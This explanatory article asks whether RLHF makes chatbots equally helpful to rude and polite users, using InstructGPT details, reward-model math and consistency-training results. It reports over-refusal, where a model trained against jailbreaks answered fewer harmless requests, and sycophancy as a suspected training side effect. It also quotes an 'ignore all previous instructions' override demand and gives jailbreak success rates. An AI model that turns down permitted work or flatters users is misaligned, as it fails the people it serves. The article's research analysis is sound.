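# Does training on human feedback make chatbots equally helpful whatever the tone of the prompt?

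## What are prompt tone and RLHF, and what would "regardless of tone" mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it, along with other kinds of training, to turn a system that continues text into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. A prompt is the text a user sends to the assistant, and its tone varies. Some people say please, some swear, and some type in a hurry. One hope behind the training is that they all get about the same help.

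Suppose someone wants to know the monthly payment on a loan. Here is the request in neutral, very polite, insulting and hurried form:

- What is the monthly payment on a £12,000 loan at 6% over five years?
- Good morning! I'd be so grateful if you could tell me the monthly payment on a £12,000 loan at 6% over five years. Thank you for your patience.
- What is the monthly payment on a £12,000 loan at 6% over five years, you useless machine? Even you can manage that.
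- whats the montly paymnt on 12000 loan 6% 5 yrs

All four have the same right answer, about £232 if the lender charges half a percent each month. The polite and insulting versions differ from the neutral one in tone, which is the attitude a prompt conveys (politeness, rudeness, flattery, threat) apart from what it asks for. Phrasing is a wider term for any way of wording the same request, including its tone, dialect, spelling and format. The hurried version differs from the neutral one mostly in spelling and format, and a reader who finds it impatient is guessing.

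Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when the same request is phrased differently. Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt sent twice can produce different replies. Only change beyond this random variation counts as prompt sensitivity.

### Tone and content

The loan example is simpler than most real cases, because people who reword a request usually change its content too. Even in the example, the hurried version dropped the pound sign, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic. Someone who takes the time to greet a chatbot may also mention that the loan carries a £300 fee or that her income drops every winter. Someone who is annoyed may leave out the interest rate. If the polite request then gets a better answer, the reason may be the information in it rather than its tone.

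OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives examples of prompts with missing content. In one, a user asks for help with a Valentine's card to her husband but gives no details. The recommended reply asks whether the card should be romantic or funny and whether there are memories to include, because a completely generic card wouldn't help her much. Another user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, and the assistant should guess Rochester, New York, list some colleges and mention the guess. A third asks for the roster of "the giants", a name that fits at least three sports teams, so the assistant should ask which one unless it already knows the user's favourite. All three prompts lack information, though none is rude. A longer, warmer prompt that mentioned the couple's honeymoon would rightly get a more personal card because of the added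 detail.

Words that look like pure tone can also carry information. Someone who writes "Please be careful, I've had three wrong answers today" is complaining, but also asking for the answer to be checked. A panicky message can show the writer's state of mind. As a rough test, words count as content if they would give a competent clerk who is indifferent to manners a reason to do the job differently. The test won't settle every case, but it classes "you useless machine" as tone and "there's a £300 fee" as content.

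Experimenters avoid the problem by keeping the question fixed and changing only the words around it. For one of its two datasets, *Mind Your Tone* (2026) took 50 multiple-choice questions and wrote each in five versions, from very polite to very rude, by adding different openings, for a total of 250 prompts. One opening is "Can I request your assistance with this question." A program sends each prompt to the model separately, extracts the chosen option and compares it with the known answer, so any consistent gap in accuracy between the tones must come from the added words.

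This design can show whether rudeness itself lowers accuracy. Even if it doesn't, rude people could still get worse answers, because their prompts may also be vaguer. Most angry people don't write a complete, well-formed question with a rude opening added, and a multiple-choice score can't detect a lazy explanation.

### From base model to chat model

Developers first train a network on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world but has no particular tendency to answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, observes that a base model may follow a quiz question with another quiz question, because quiz questions in its training text tend to appear one after another. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback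 and post-training*, Lambert (2026) gives a similar example, using a half-finished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A chat model, which is a base model trained further to be an assistant, says that Bush was president, gives his dates in office and stops.

So the base model already contained the fact but did not reliably answer questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their work on InstructGPT made a particular sequence of further training standard.

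The sequence begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to prompts, and the model trains on these examples until it produces similar answers. This step alone gets a model to answer questions instead of continuing their text.

Training on example answers has limits, though, because people can often recognise a good answer much more easily than they can write one or state a rule for it. Lambert illustrates this with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer talks about the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing. The other says that people built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. Almost anyone can pick the better answer for a six-year-old without being able to write a formula for the choice.

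RLHF uses that kind of judgement. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and people choose between them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people would probably prefer.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The chat model writes answers to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle then repeats. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the chat model moves away from the answers the starting model would have given. They add it because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, and training without the penalty can produce answers that score well but that nobody would like.

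No person reads the answers in that last stage, so human preferences affect the chatbot only through the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their hired labelers and the researchers themselves. If those people favor agreement slightly too much, the reward model can pass that preference on to the chatbot. This is one suspected cause of sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

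### RLHF among the other stages

That was the recipe in 2022, and a chatbot released in 2026 has usually been through much more training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes rewards by source. Besides human feedback, there are verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a sum with the known solution. There are also rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model applies to an answer and combines into a score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that companies rarely run the RLHF sequence only once. They keep updating the preference data, the test prompts and the reward models.

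The word "human" is now used more loosely as well. Lambert remarks that much of the feedback now comes from AI models that compare the answers. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, the RLHF stage takes prompts from a public collection of human preferences but does not train on that collection's preference labels. An openly available reward model supplies all the scores, and the developers subtract a penalty for long answers. The stage is still called RLHF, although nobody collected new human judgements for it.

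Other developers leave RLHF out of their reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in its reinforcement-learning data has an answer that a program can check, so a separate reward model would only add noise. The large companies still use human preferences, but as one kind of data among many. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning alongside software code, synthetic text, mathematical data and prose in many languages.

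If a released chatbot treats a rude prompt and a polite one alike, the cause may be RLHF, but it may also be SFT, months of training on mathematics problems that didn't involve manners, or simply a better base model. Lambert thinks the base model limits how good a chatbot can become, and later training brings it up to that limit. The cause is just as hard to identify when the chatbot treats the two prompts differently. The cleanest test compares one model immediately before and after its RLHF stage, but outsiders can run it only when a developer releases both versions. Most experiments on tone use finished products, so they can show how a chatbot behaves but not which part of its training made it behave that way.

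### Three readings of "regardless of tone"

"Equally helpful regardless of tone" can mean that the answers are equally correct, that the model puts in equal effort and is equally willing to help, or that it replies in an identical manner. A model can easily meet one of these standards and miss another. In the loan example, the polite writer might get £232, the working, the total interest of roughly £1,920 and a reminder to ask about fees, while the insulting writer gets only "£232." Both answers are correct, but the model put less effort into the second. If both writers got the full answer and the polite one also got a "Good morning!", the replies would be equal in correctness and effort and differ only in manner.

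OpenAI writes in its Model Spec that on objective questions the factual part of an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". The sentence comes from a passage against sycophancy, which is mainly about users who state their own opinion along with the question, but the wording is broad enough to cover insults and typing errors.

The case for equal effort requires more inference. The same document tells the assistant to ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards across similar situations. For example, a proof of the Pythagorean theorem should get the same mark whether Mike or Maria submits it. That rule concerns names and demographic traits, but applying it to rudeness is a reasonable extension. The document's sample prompts also point toward equal effort. In one, a user writes in all lower case, "when i stand up too quickly, i get dizzy", and the recommended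 reply is a full explanation with likely causes and advice on when to see a doctor.

A model's willingness to help may also depend on tone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model shows no aversion to tasks given in a cold or contemptuous manner, which it says was not the case for the company's previous models. The finding comes from an assessment of model welfare and concerns aversion to tasks, not the quality of the work, but it suggests that contempt in a prompt made some difference to earlier models.

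Developers don't want chatbots to respond in the same manner to every prompt. Under OpenAI's document, for example, a chatbot should chat casually when a user brings up anchovy ice cream, but acknowledge the person's feelings before anything else when a user mentions suicide. It is harder to say whether a chatbot should also become warmer when complimented or colder when insulted.

These documents are evidence of what developers are trying to do, not of what their chatbots do, but they are fairly directly linked to training. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI said it intended the first version as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers who work on RLHF. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says the current version partly describes behaviour and partly sets a target for training.

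So the aim plausibly covers correctness and effort but lets manner vary. It would cover effort because Ouyang and colleagues set out to build a model that acts on the user's intention, and someone who types "you useless machine" wants to learn the monthly payment just as a polite user does. But intention also includes how much of an answer someone wants. A curt prompt can be a good sign that the writer wants one line and no lecture, and a one-line reply is then good service. Length alone is therefore a poor measure of effort. A fairer measure is whether the reply leaves out something the user needed, such as a fee that makes a £232 loan more expensive.

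## Why is training on human feedback expected to make tone matter less?

A base model only continues text, so it is likely to follow a rude message with whatever tended to follow rude messages in its training data, which on the web is often more rudeness. Training on human feedback is supposed to weaken the link between a rude prompt and a rude reply by rewarding the model for doing what the user wanted.

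### A rude question on a forum

Someone might post on a programming forum, "why does this stupid loop skip half my list??? python is garbage". The usual cause is that the code deletes items from the list while looping over it, which anyone who knows Python could explain in a sentence. But a base model predicts how the web page will continue, and that explanation is the only helpful one among several reasonable predictions. The next poster might instead tell the writer to learn the language before insulting it, or agree that Python is garbage. A moderator might lock the thread, or the page might move on to somebody else's question.

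An example with invented numbers shows how the insult could lower the quality of the answer. Suppose such pages are either help threads, where the next post has the right explanation 80% of the time, or quarrels, where it does 20% of the time. If a polite version of the question makes a help thread 90% likely, the chance of a right explanation is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the rude version makes a help thread only 50% likely, the chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. A good predictor uses the insult as evidence about what kind of page this is, so the answer can get worse without the model taking offence. Bad spelling could have the same effect if careless questions tend to get careless answers.

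Ouyang and colleagues published examples of GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT, continuing a prompt instead of answering it. When they asked it in French for a story about a frog travelling through time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they say GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. Neither prompt is rude, but GPT-3 continued each one as the kind of document it resembled, and a prompt's tone is another cue to what kind of document it is.

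People who used GPT-3 learned to work around this by writing the start of a document whose natural continuation was the answer they wanted. In one sample prompt, a parent says that their second grader asked what a passage means, includes the passage, and stops where the parent's simple version would begin. The equivalent sample for InstructGPT is simply a request to summarize the passage for a second-grade student.

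### How InstructGPT learned from raters

To get from the first kind of prompt to the second, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors began by writing example answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. They had written most of those prompts themselves (11,295 of 12,725), because the project needed plain instructions to start from and GPT-3's users rarely sent any.

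The later stages relied much more on real users. Customers wrote 80% of the about 33,000 prompts used for comparisons and all of the roughly 31,000 used for reinforcement learning. These customers were trying out early InstructGPT models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. A quarter of the reinforcement-learning prompts were 19 tokens or shorter, about one brief sentence.

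For each comparison prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the reward model was trained on far more comparisons than prompts. It learned to score answers so that the difference between two scores gives the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. A rater has an even chance of preferring either of two answers with equal scores, about a 73% chance of preferring one that scores a point higher, and about 88% if it scores two points higher. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the language model then wrote about 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt, and the reward for each was its reward-model score minus the KL penalty.

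This depends on what the raters rewarded. Ouyang and colleagues told them to do their best to infer what the user intended, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The appendix contains fuller instructions for the final evaluation of the models, whose examples of helpful behaviour include "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it" and asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing. For borderline cases, they told raters to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. Raters could also tick a box on the rating form if an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

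The instructions changed during the project, so raters may not have read exactly these words when producing the training data. During training, raters put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If anything, the order used in training is more favourable to someone who asks a rude but harmless question.

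Suppose a rater has to rank four answers to the Python post. One explains the bug, one explains it after a lecture on manners, one insults the user back, and one joins in complaining about Python. A rater who follows the instructions puts the plain explanation first and the insult at or near the bottom. The reward model learns to give the explanation a high score even though the prompt contains an insult. Reinforcement learning then makes the chat model more likely to write the explanation, even though training on web pages may have made a quarrel likely.

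### What the raters preferred

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. Raters preferred the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take three points. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the full-sized GPT-3.

In another comparison, two members of the team each spent an hour looking for the best text, including worked examples, to put before users' prompts so that GPT-3 would behave like an assistant. They kept the version whose answers got the highest reward-model scores. Raters still preferred InstructGPT, but only 71% of the time, give or take four points. The added text nearly doubled GPT-3's share of wins, from about 15% to 29%, without changing the network or what users were asking for. GPT-3's performance therefore depended a lot on how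 a prompt was set up, and InstructGPT did better even without the added text.

There is decent evidence that InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 didn't depend on one style of prompt. Customers had written the test prompts for InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results didn't change significantly.

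These experiments don't test tone, though, because they compare two models on the same prompt. Preference rates are relative, so InstructGPT could beat GPT-3 on 85% of polite prompts and 85% of rude ones while giving worse answers to the rude ones, as long as GPT-3's answers got worse too. Not all of the gain came from RLHF, since the model trained only on the contractors' demonstrations already did better than GPT-3 with its special opening.

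The closest experiment to a test of tone in the InstructGPT work measured toxicity, which Ouyang and colleagues defined for their raters as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable text". They gave the models the beginnings of sentences, some of them toxic, and measured the toxicity of the continuations. When the prompt also asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

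So the training made the model follow instructions about tone more closely, but by itself it did little to stop a nasty opening from leading to a nasty ending. The Python post is a somewhat different case, because the person insulting Python wants the loop to work, while someone who types half a sentence may well want the rest in the same style. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that RLHF makes a model indifferent to the tone of its input.

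### From following intent to ignoring tone

To conclude that a model trained to follow users' intentions will also give rude and polite users equal help, one has to assume roughly the following:

1. Raters reward the answer that serves what the user meant, whatever the user's manner.
2. The training prompts include enough different tones and styles for the reward model to learn this.
3. The chat model carries the lesson over to wordings that weren't in its training.

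If all of this is true, the rude and polite versions of a question have the same best answer, and training pushes the model towards that answer in both cases. The argument is good, but some parts of it have stronger evidence than others.

The raters' instructions suggest that they would reward responses that fit the user's intent. But raters had to guess that intent from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess may differ from what the user had in mind. Raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Still, their tastes don't seem to have been unusual, since a separate group of contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the raters did.

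In Anthropic's early work, the people judging replies didn't have to guess what a message meant, because they had written it themselves. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold conversations with a model and choose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each step. But the researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, so if a crowdworker thought a curt message deserved a curt reply, that preference went into the data.

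There is good evidence that the training data included clumsy prompts, but little evidence that it included rude ones. The sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues wrote to resemble real usage include "who are the indiginous people of New Zealand?", a set of driving directions full of mistakes, and the three words "start with where". The real data probably had plenty like these, although the rule about skipping very unclear tasks would have removed some of the worst. It is harder to tell how many prompts were rude, because the published list of labels that contractors applied to them covers features such as ambiguity, sensitive content and explicit constraints, but not politeness. The customers had also come off a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees and their networks. People trying out a new tool they had asked to use probably swear at it less than people using a chatbot because they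 are locked out of their bank account.

Bai and colleagues deliberately collected hostile conversations in a separate task, where they invited crowdworkers to provoke the model into saying something harmful, either by asking for help with a crime such as bank robbery or by getting it to use toxic language. At each step the crowdworkers picked the worse of two replies, so that training could discourage it. A model can learn from this not to answer abuse with abuse. Bai and colleagues report that reward models trained on both this data and the helpfulness data could favour helpful behaviour where appropriate while encouraging polite refusals of harmful requests. But the people in this task were trying to cause trouble, so their conversations provide little information about how the model should treat someone who is rude and just wants a loop fixed.

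The lesson may or may not carry over to wordings outside the training data, and Ouyang and colleagues found evidence both ways. At least 96% of their data was in English, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages. It wrote a French story about a frog, for example, while GPT-3 needed more careful prompting. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The team suspected that few training prompts had contained a false premise, and that the model hadn't generalised well to new prompts that did.

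I think an ordinary insult is more like the French case than the socks case, because the request is intact and the model only has to ignore a few words around it.

Flattery and confidently stated opinions are more like the socks example, because the easy mistake is to accept the user's framing. So the argument from intent could hold for rudeness but fail for flattery.

### What developers say they want

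OpenAI's current rules still include the idea in those 2022 instructions. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. A user who pastes in only an error message probably wants an explanation, and the assistant should give one. If a user seems to have left out a "not", the assistant should check before doing anything with serious consequences.

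OpenAI also tells the assistant to interpret requests "helpfully and respectfully, assuming positive intent", to presume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to refuse only when the rules require it. Together, these rules imply that the Python post is a request for a working loop and that the insult is no reason to refuse it or do it badly. This is still an inference, because the rule about positive intent is for ambiguous instructions, and a rude instruction can be clear.

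OpenAI says more directly that pressure shouldn't affect how the assistant interprets its higher-ranking rules, even if a user demands in capital letters that it ignore all previous instructions or claims that thousands of people will die if it doesn't comply. In one example, a user shouts at a car dealer's chatbot to sell a car for $1, and the recommended reply is "Sorry, I can't do that." OpenAI wrote these passages to deal with manipulation, but they imply that shouting and threats shouldn't change the limits on what the assistant will do.

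OpenAI calls some of its defaults guidelines, which context can override without an explicit request from the user. For example, asking a chatbot to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. A user's casual style could plausibly count as context too, so a more casual reply to a casual message would be consistent with the rules.

In these passages, OpenAI says factual answers shouldn't depend on phrasing, but it doesn't otherwise state that tone shouldn't matter, and it only implies that rude users should get equal effort. Bai and colleagues didn't take a position, since they said their goal was not to define or prescribe what "helpful" means.

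OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 version adds guidance on teenagers and on being clear about the assistant's capabilities. It also clarifies how to handle false or unsupported premises, the problem InstructGPT had with the socks. The summary lists no change to the rules on intent or good faith.

OpenAI admitted in the 2025 version of its spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), writing on the company's alignment blog, call the spec a "north star" and introduce tests of how well models follow it.

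## How much tone sensitivity does the training objective remove?

Under fairly simple assumptions, RLHF makes good answers more likely whatever the tone, but it preserves part of the initial difference between tones. This follows from two formulas, one for how the reward model learns from raters' choices and one for how the chat model learns from the reward model.

### What raters' comparisons leave out

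The reward model gives a score r(x, a) to an answer a for a prompt x. To fit the scores to human choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in a form equivalent to this:

P(a preferred to b | x) = sigmoid(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. At z = 1 it gives 73%, the chance mentioned earlier for an answer that scores one point higher than its rival.

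Both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt. If we add a constant c(x) to every score for that prompt, it cancels:

(r(x, a) + c(x)) − (r(x, b) + c(x)) = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

The predicted choices stay the same, so no number of choices can determine c(x). Suppose four answers to the neutral loan question deserve 6, 5, 4 and 3 points, and four answers to the insulting version deserve 2, 1, 0 and −1. Raters would rank both sets in the same order and with the same confidence. The insulting user's best answer is worse than the neutral user's worst, but the data don't include this difference because nobody ranks the two sets against each other.

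Developers have to set the level of the scores some other way. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their rewards by the same amount so that the contractors' example answers scored zero on average, which leaves any difference between tones unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier projects that made the average score zero for each prompt, which would erase any difference in average score between a rude prompt and a polite one.

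InstructGPT's raters also scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7. Researchers could have compared those scores between rude and polite prompts, but the reward model's training loss used only the rankings.

The missing constant doesn't matter to the reinforcement-learning stage either, as Rafailov and colleagues show. This stage changes the chat model's answers but not the prompts it receives, so adding the same bonus to every answer to a rude prompt doesn't change which answers training favors. Human comparisons can therefore teach the model that an explanation is better than an insult, whether the prompt is rude or polite, but they don't set a target of being equally helpful to both.

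### How the starting gap survives

In the reinforcement-learning stage, training tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / p0(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chat model now gives answer y to prompt x, and p0(y|x) is the probability it had at the start of this stage, normally after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. For each prompt, the best possible chat model is

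π*(y|x) = p0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this expression into the objective. For a given prompt, the average becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Training can't affect the first part. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so that is where the maximum lies.

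Now take a good answer g and a bad answer b. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z(x), and taking logarithms gives

log(π*(g|x) / π*(b|x)) = log(p0(g|x) / p0(b|x)) + (r(x, g) − r(x, b))/β

The left side is the log odds of the good answer after training, which equal the starting log odds plus the reward difference divided by β. If the reward difference is the same in both tones, training adds the same amount to the log odds in each, so the gap between them doesn't change.

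On the probability scale, the gap does shrink. Say the chat model explains the Python bug 50% of the time when the question is neutral and 30% of the time when it is rude, and gives a bad answer otherwise. If the good answer scores 3β more than the bad one, its odds increase by a factor of e³, about 20. The neutral odds go from 1 to 20.1, a probability of 95.3%. The rude odds go from 0.43 to 8.6, a probability of 89.6%, so the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 5.7.

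| Reward difference | Good answer, neutral | Good answer, rude | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0 |
| 1β | 73.1% | 53.8% | 19.3 |
| 2β | 88.1% | 76.0% | 12.1 |
| 3β | 95.3% | 89.6% | 5.7 |
| 5β | 99.3% | 98.5% | 0.9 |

Training can remove most of the gap even though nothing in the objective is designed to do so, because both probabilities approach the same upper limit.

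The reduction in tone sensitivity looks less impressive if we count failures. Before training, the rude user gets a bad answer 1.4 times as often as the neutral user (70% against 50%). After a boost of 3β, the rude user gets one 2.2 times as often (10.4% against 4.7%). Both users are much better off, but the rude user gets a larger share of the remaining bad answers.

On hard questions, the gap can even grow in percentage points. If the good answer starts with a probability of 10% for the neutral prompt and 4% for the rude one, the same boost of 3β raises these to about 69% and 46%, which widens the gap from 6 points to more than 23. The gap shrinks towards zero only when the good answer becomes very likely in both tones. A test that uses easy questions could therefore find almost no effect of tone, even if tone still has a large effect on how the chatbot answers hard ones.

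### Four simplifications

The calculation relies on four assumptions, none of which is quite true: that there are only two possible answers, that training reaches its optimum, that the penalty stays fixed, and that prompts don't affect each other.

A real chatbot has countless possible answers. The formula still holds for any two of them, but tone may change which good and bad answers are available. Suppose half of the good answers to the rude Python question include a lecture on manners, which lowers their score by 1β. The total chance of a good answer after training is then 85.5% instead of 89.6%. Now suppose instead that none of the good answers include a lecture, but half of the bad ones are insults, which score 1β less than an ordinary bad answer. The chance then rises to 92.6%, and the gap with the neutral prompt is under 3 points. This second case is an argument in favour of RLHF.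 If rudeness mostly makes the starting model produce answers that raters especially dislike, training will correct the answers to rude prompts more strongly than the answers to neutral ones.

Training also stops before it reaches the optimum. In a simple version of the algorithm, with two possible answers and a separate setting for each prompt, the first update changes the log odds in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of the good answer. That gives 0.25 for a prompt at 50% and 0.21 for a rude one at 30%, so the rude prompt improves a little more slowly at first. At 1% the figure is only 0.01, because the model has to produce a good answer before the reward model can reward it. If the chance stayed at 1%, all of InstructGPT's eight or so answers to a prompt would be bad 92% of the time. A short training run can therefore widen the gap in log odds.

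Ouyang and colleagues also added a term to InstructGPT's objective that trained the model to keep predicting ordinary web text, because RLHF alone had made it worse at some standard language tasks. With this term, the formula for the optimum no longer holds exactly. The term could preserve some of the model's tendency to answer rudeness with rudeness, although it applies to web pages and not to customers' prompts.

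The reward difference and β matter only through their ratio, so halving β has the same effect as doubling the reward difference. A developer who weakens the penalty by lowering β therefore moves down the table. With a reward difference of 3 points, the gap is 5.7 points when β is 1 and about 0.3 when β is one half. If the developer drops the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer and the starting gap disappears, provided the model still produces that answer often enough to learn it.

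Developers keep the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also stops the chat model from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer. Weakening the penalty reduces the starting model's influence and increases the reward model's. That is acceptable if the reward model ranks the good answer first whatever the tone. But if the rewording leads it to rank a bad answer first for the rude prompt, a chatbot trained without a penalty would end up giving the bad answer every time, even though it started out giving good answers 30% of the time.

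### When few training prompts are rude

One network handles all the prompts, so an adjustment made for one changes the answers to others, although the last simplification treated each prompt as a separate problem. These side effects matter a great deal when a tone is rare in the training data, because the objective is an average over the training prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were rude, a dataset the size of InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning set would contain about 31 rude prompts, and the model could do badly on all of them with hardly any effect on the average.

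If no training prompt is rude, the gap after training depends on how much of the boost from neutral prompts carries over to rude ones. If none did, the neutral Python question would improve to 95.3% while the rude one stayed at 30%, widening the gap from 20 points to 65. If the whole boost carried over, the rude question would reach 89.6%, as before. If half did, it would reach about 66%, far above 30% but still 29 points below the neutral question. Roughly two thirds of the boost has to carry over just to keep the gap at 20 points.

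InstructGPT's success with languages that were rare in its training data is some reason to expect much of the training to carry over to unfamiliar tones. But variety in the training prompts mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those models' answers 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. The team suspected this was partly because the public collections had a narrower range of inputs. This is evidence more about kinds of task than about tone, and InstructGPT also had the advantage of training on human comparisons.

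Routine data cleaning may have made it harder for the model to learn about tone. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. The loan question and the same question followed by "you useless machine" would be a likely candidate for removal, even though such a pair shows that a change in tone can leave the task unchanged.

Reinforcement learning can also create sensitivity to wording. In *PromptRL* (2026), the image generator SD3 initially did as well or better when another model paraphrased its prompts. After reinforcement learning with FlowGRPO, it scored 0.92 on the original prompts but only 0.81 on paraphrases with the same meaning. The training had partly fitted the model to the wording of its prompts. Image generators work differently from chatbots and this reward wasn't human feedback, so the size of the drop can't be applied to chatbots, but the result shows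 that increasing reward on the training prompts doesn't necessarily reduce sensitivity to phrasing.

### Training on the difference between prompts

If equal treatment is the goal, the direct remedy is to put it in the objective. Consistency training does this by taking two versions of a prompt that differ only in an irrelevant cue and penalising the model when it responds differently. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give the general loss:

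L = E[d(f(x, τ1), f(x, τ2))]

Here x is the request, τ1 and τ2 are two ways of presenting it (for tone, such as a neutral wording and a rude one), f is the part of the model's behaviour that should match, d measures how far apart the two results are, and E is the average over requests and presentations. This loss depends directly on how much f differs between the two prompts, unlike a comparison between two answers to one prompt.

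The simplest version has the cumbersome name of bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The developer takes a clean prompt x0, lets the starting model answer it, and then fine-tunes the model to give that same answer y to a version x′ that contains the cue. The loss for each pair is

L = −log π(y | x′)

Over many sampled answers, this loss is lowest when the model answers x′ with the same probabilities it originally had for x0. In the Python example, BCT would train the model until its 89.6% on the rude prompt rose to match its original 95.3% on the neutral one. No human has to write or rank anything, but someone has to decide which cues are irrelevant.

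*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested BCT on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. The cue was a user's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The paper also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which penalises the squared distance between the network's internal activations on the prompts with and without the cue, over the text that both prompts share at the end. ACT doesn't use the model's answer. The numbers below are how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

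| Model | Before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The four Gemma models improved by around 10 to 15 points, while Gemini, which was better to begin with, gained 3 points from BCT and almost nothing from ACT. Accuracy on the ordinary questions changed little under BCT, rising by about a point for Gemma 3 27B, for example, and falling by about a point for Gemini. The user's opinion still influenced all the models after training. Gemma 3 27B picked the suggested wrong answer on about a fifth of the questions, although some of those would be ordinary mistakes.

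In the same experiments, Irpan and colleagues also took the model's answers to the clean prompt and to the prompt with the cue, and trained the model to prefer the clean-prompt answer when it saw the cue. They used direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which pursues the usual RLHF objective without a separate reward model. This worked best of all for the smallest model, which rose from 48.9% to 72.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 86.0% to 73.0%. Preference data can therefore contain information about two tones if developers deliberately move answers between prompts, but the results were unreliable.

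Models may also be sensitive to paraphrasing. *RoParQ* (2025) collected exam questions that models got right in some wordings and wrong in others, and used paraphrases in further training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's consistency score, which is higher when accuracy varies less between wordings, rose from 2.186 to 2.629. The scale makes it hard to say how many users would notice the improvement.

Training a model to ignore a cue can make it less helpful. Irpan and colleagues also used BCT against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. On one test, the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests in a test set chosen because they resembled harmful ones, down from 98.1% to 73.1%. A model trained to disregard tone could similarly miss the request to be careful in "Please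 be careful, I've had three wrong answers today".

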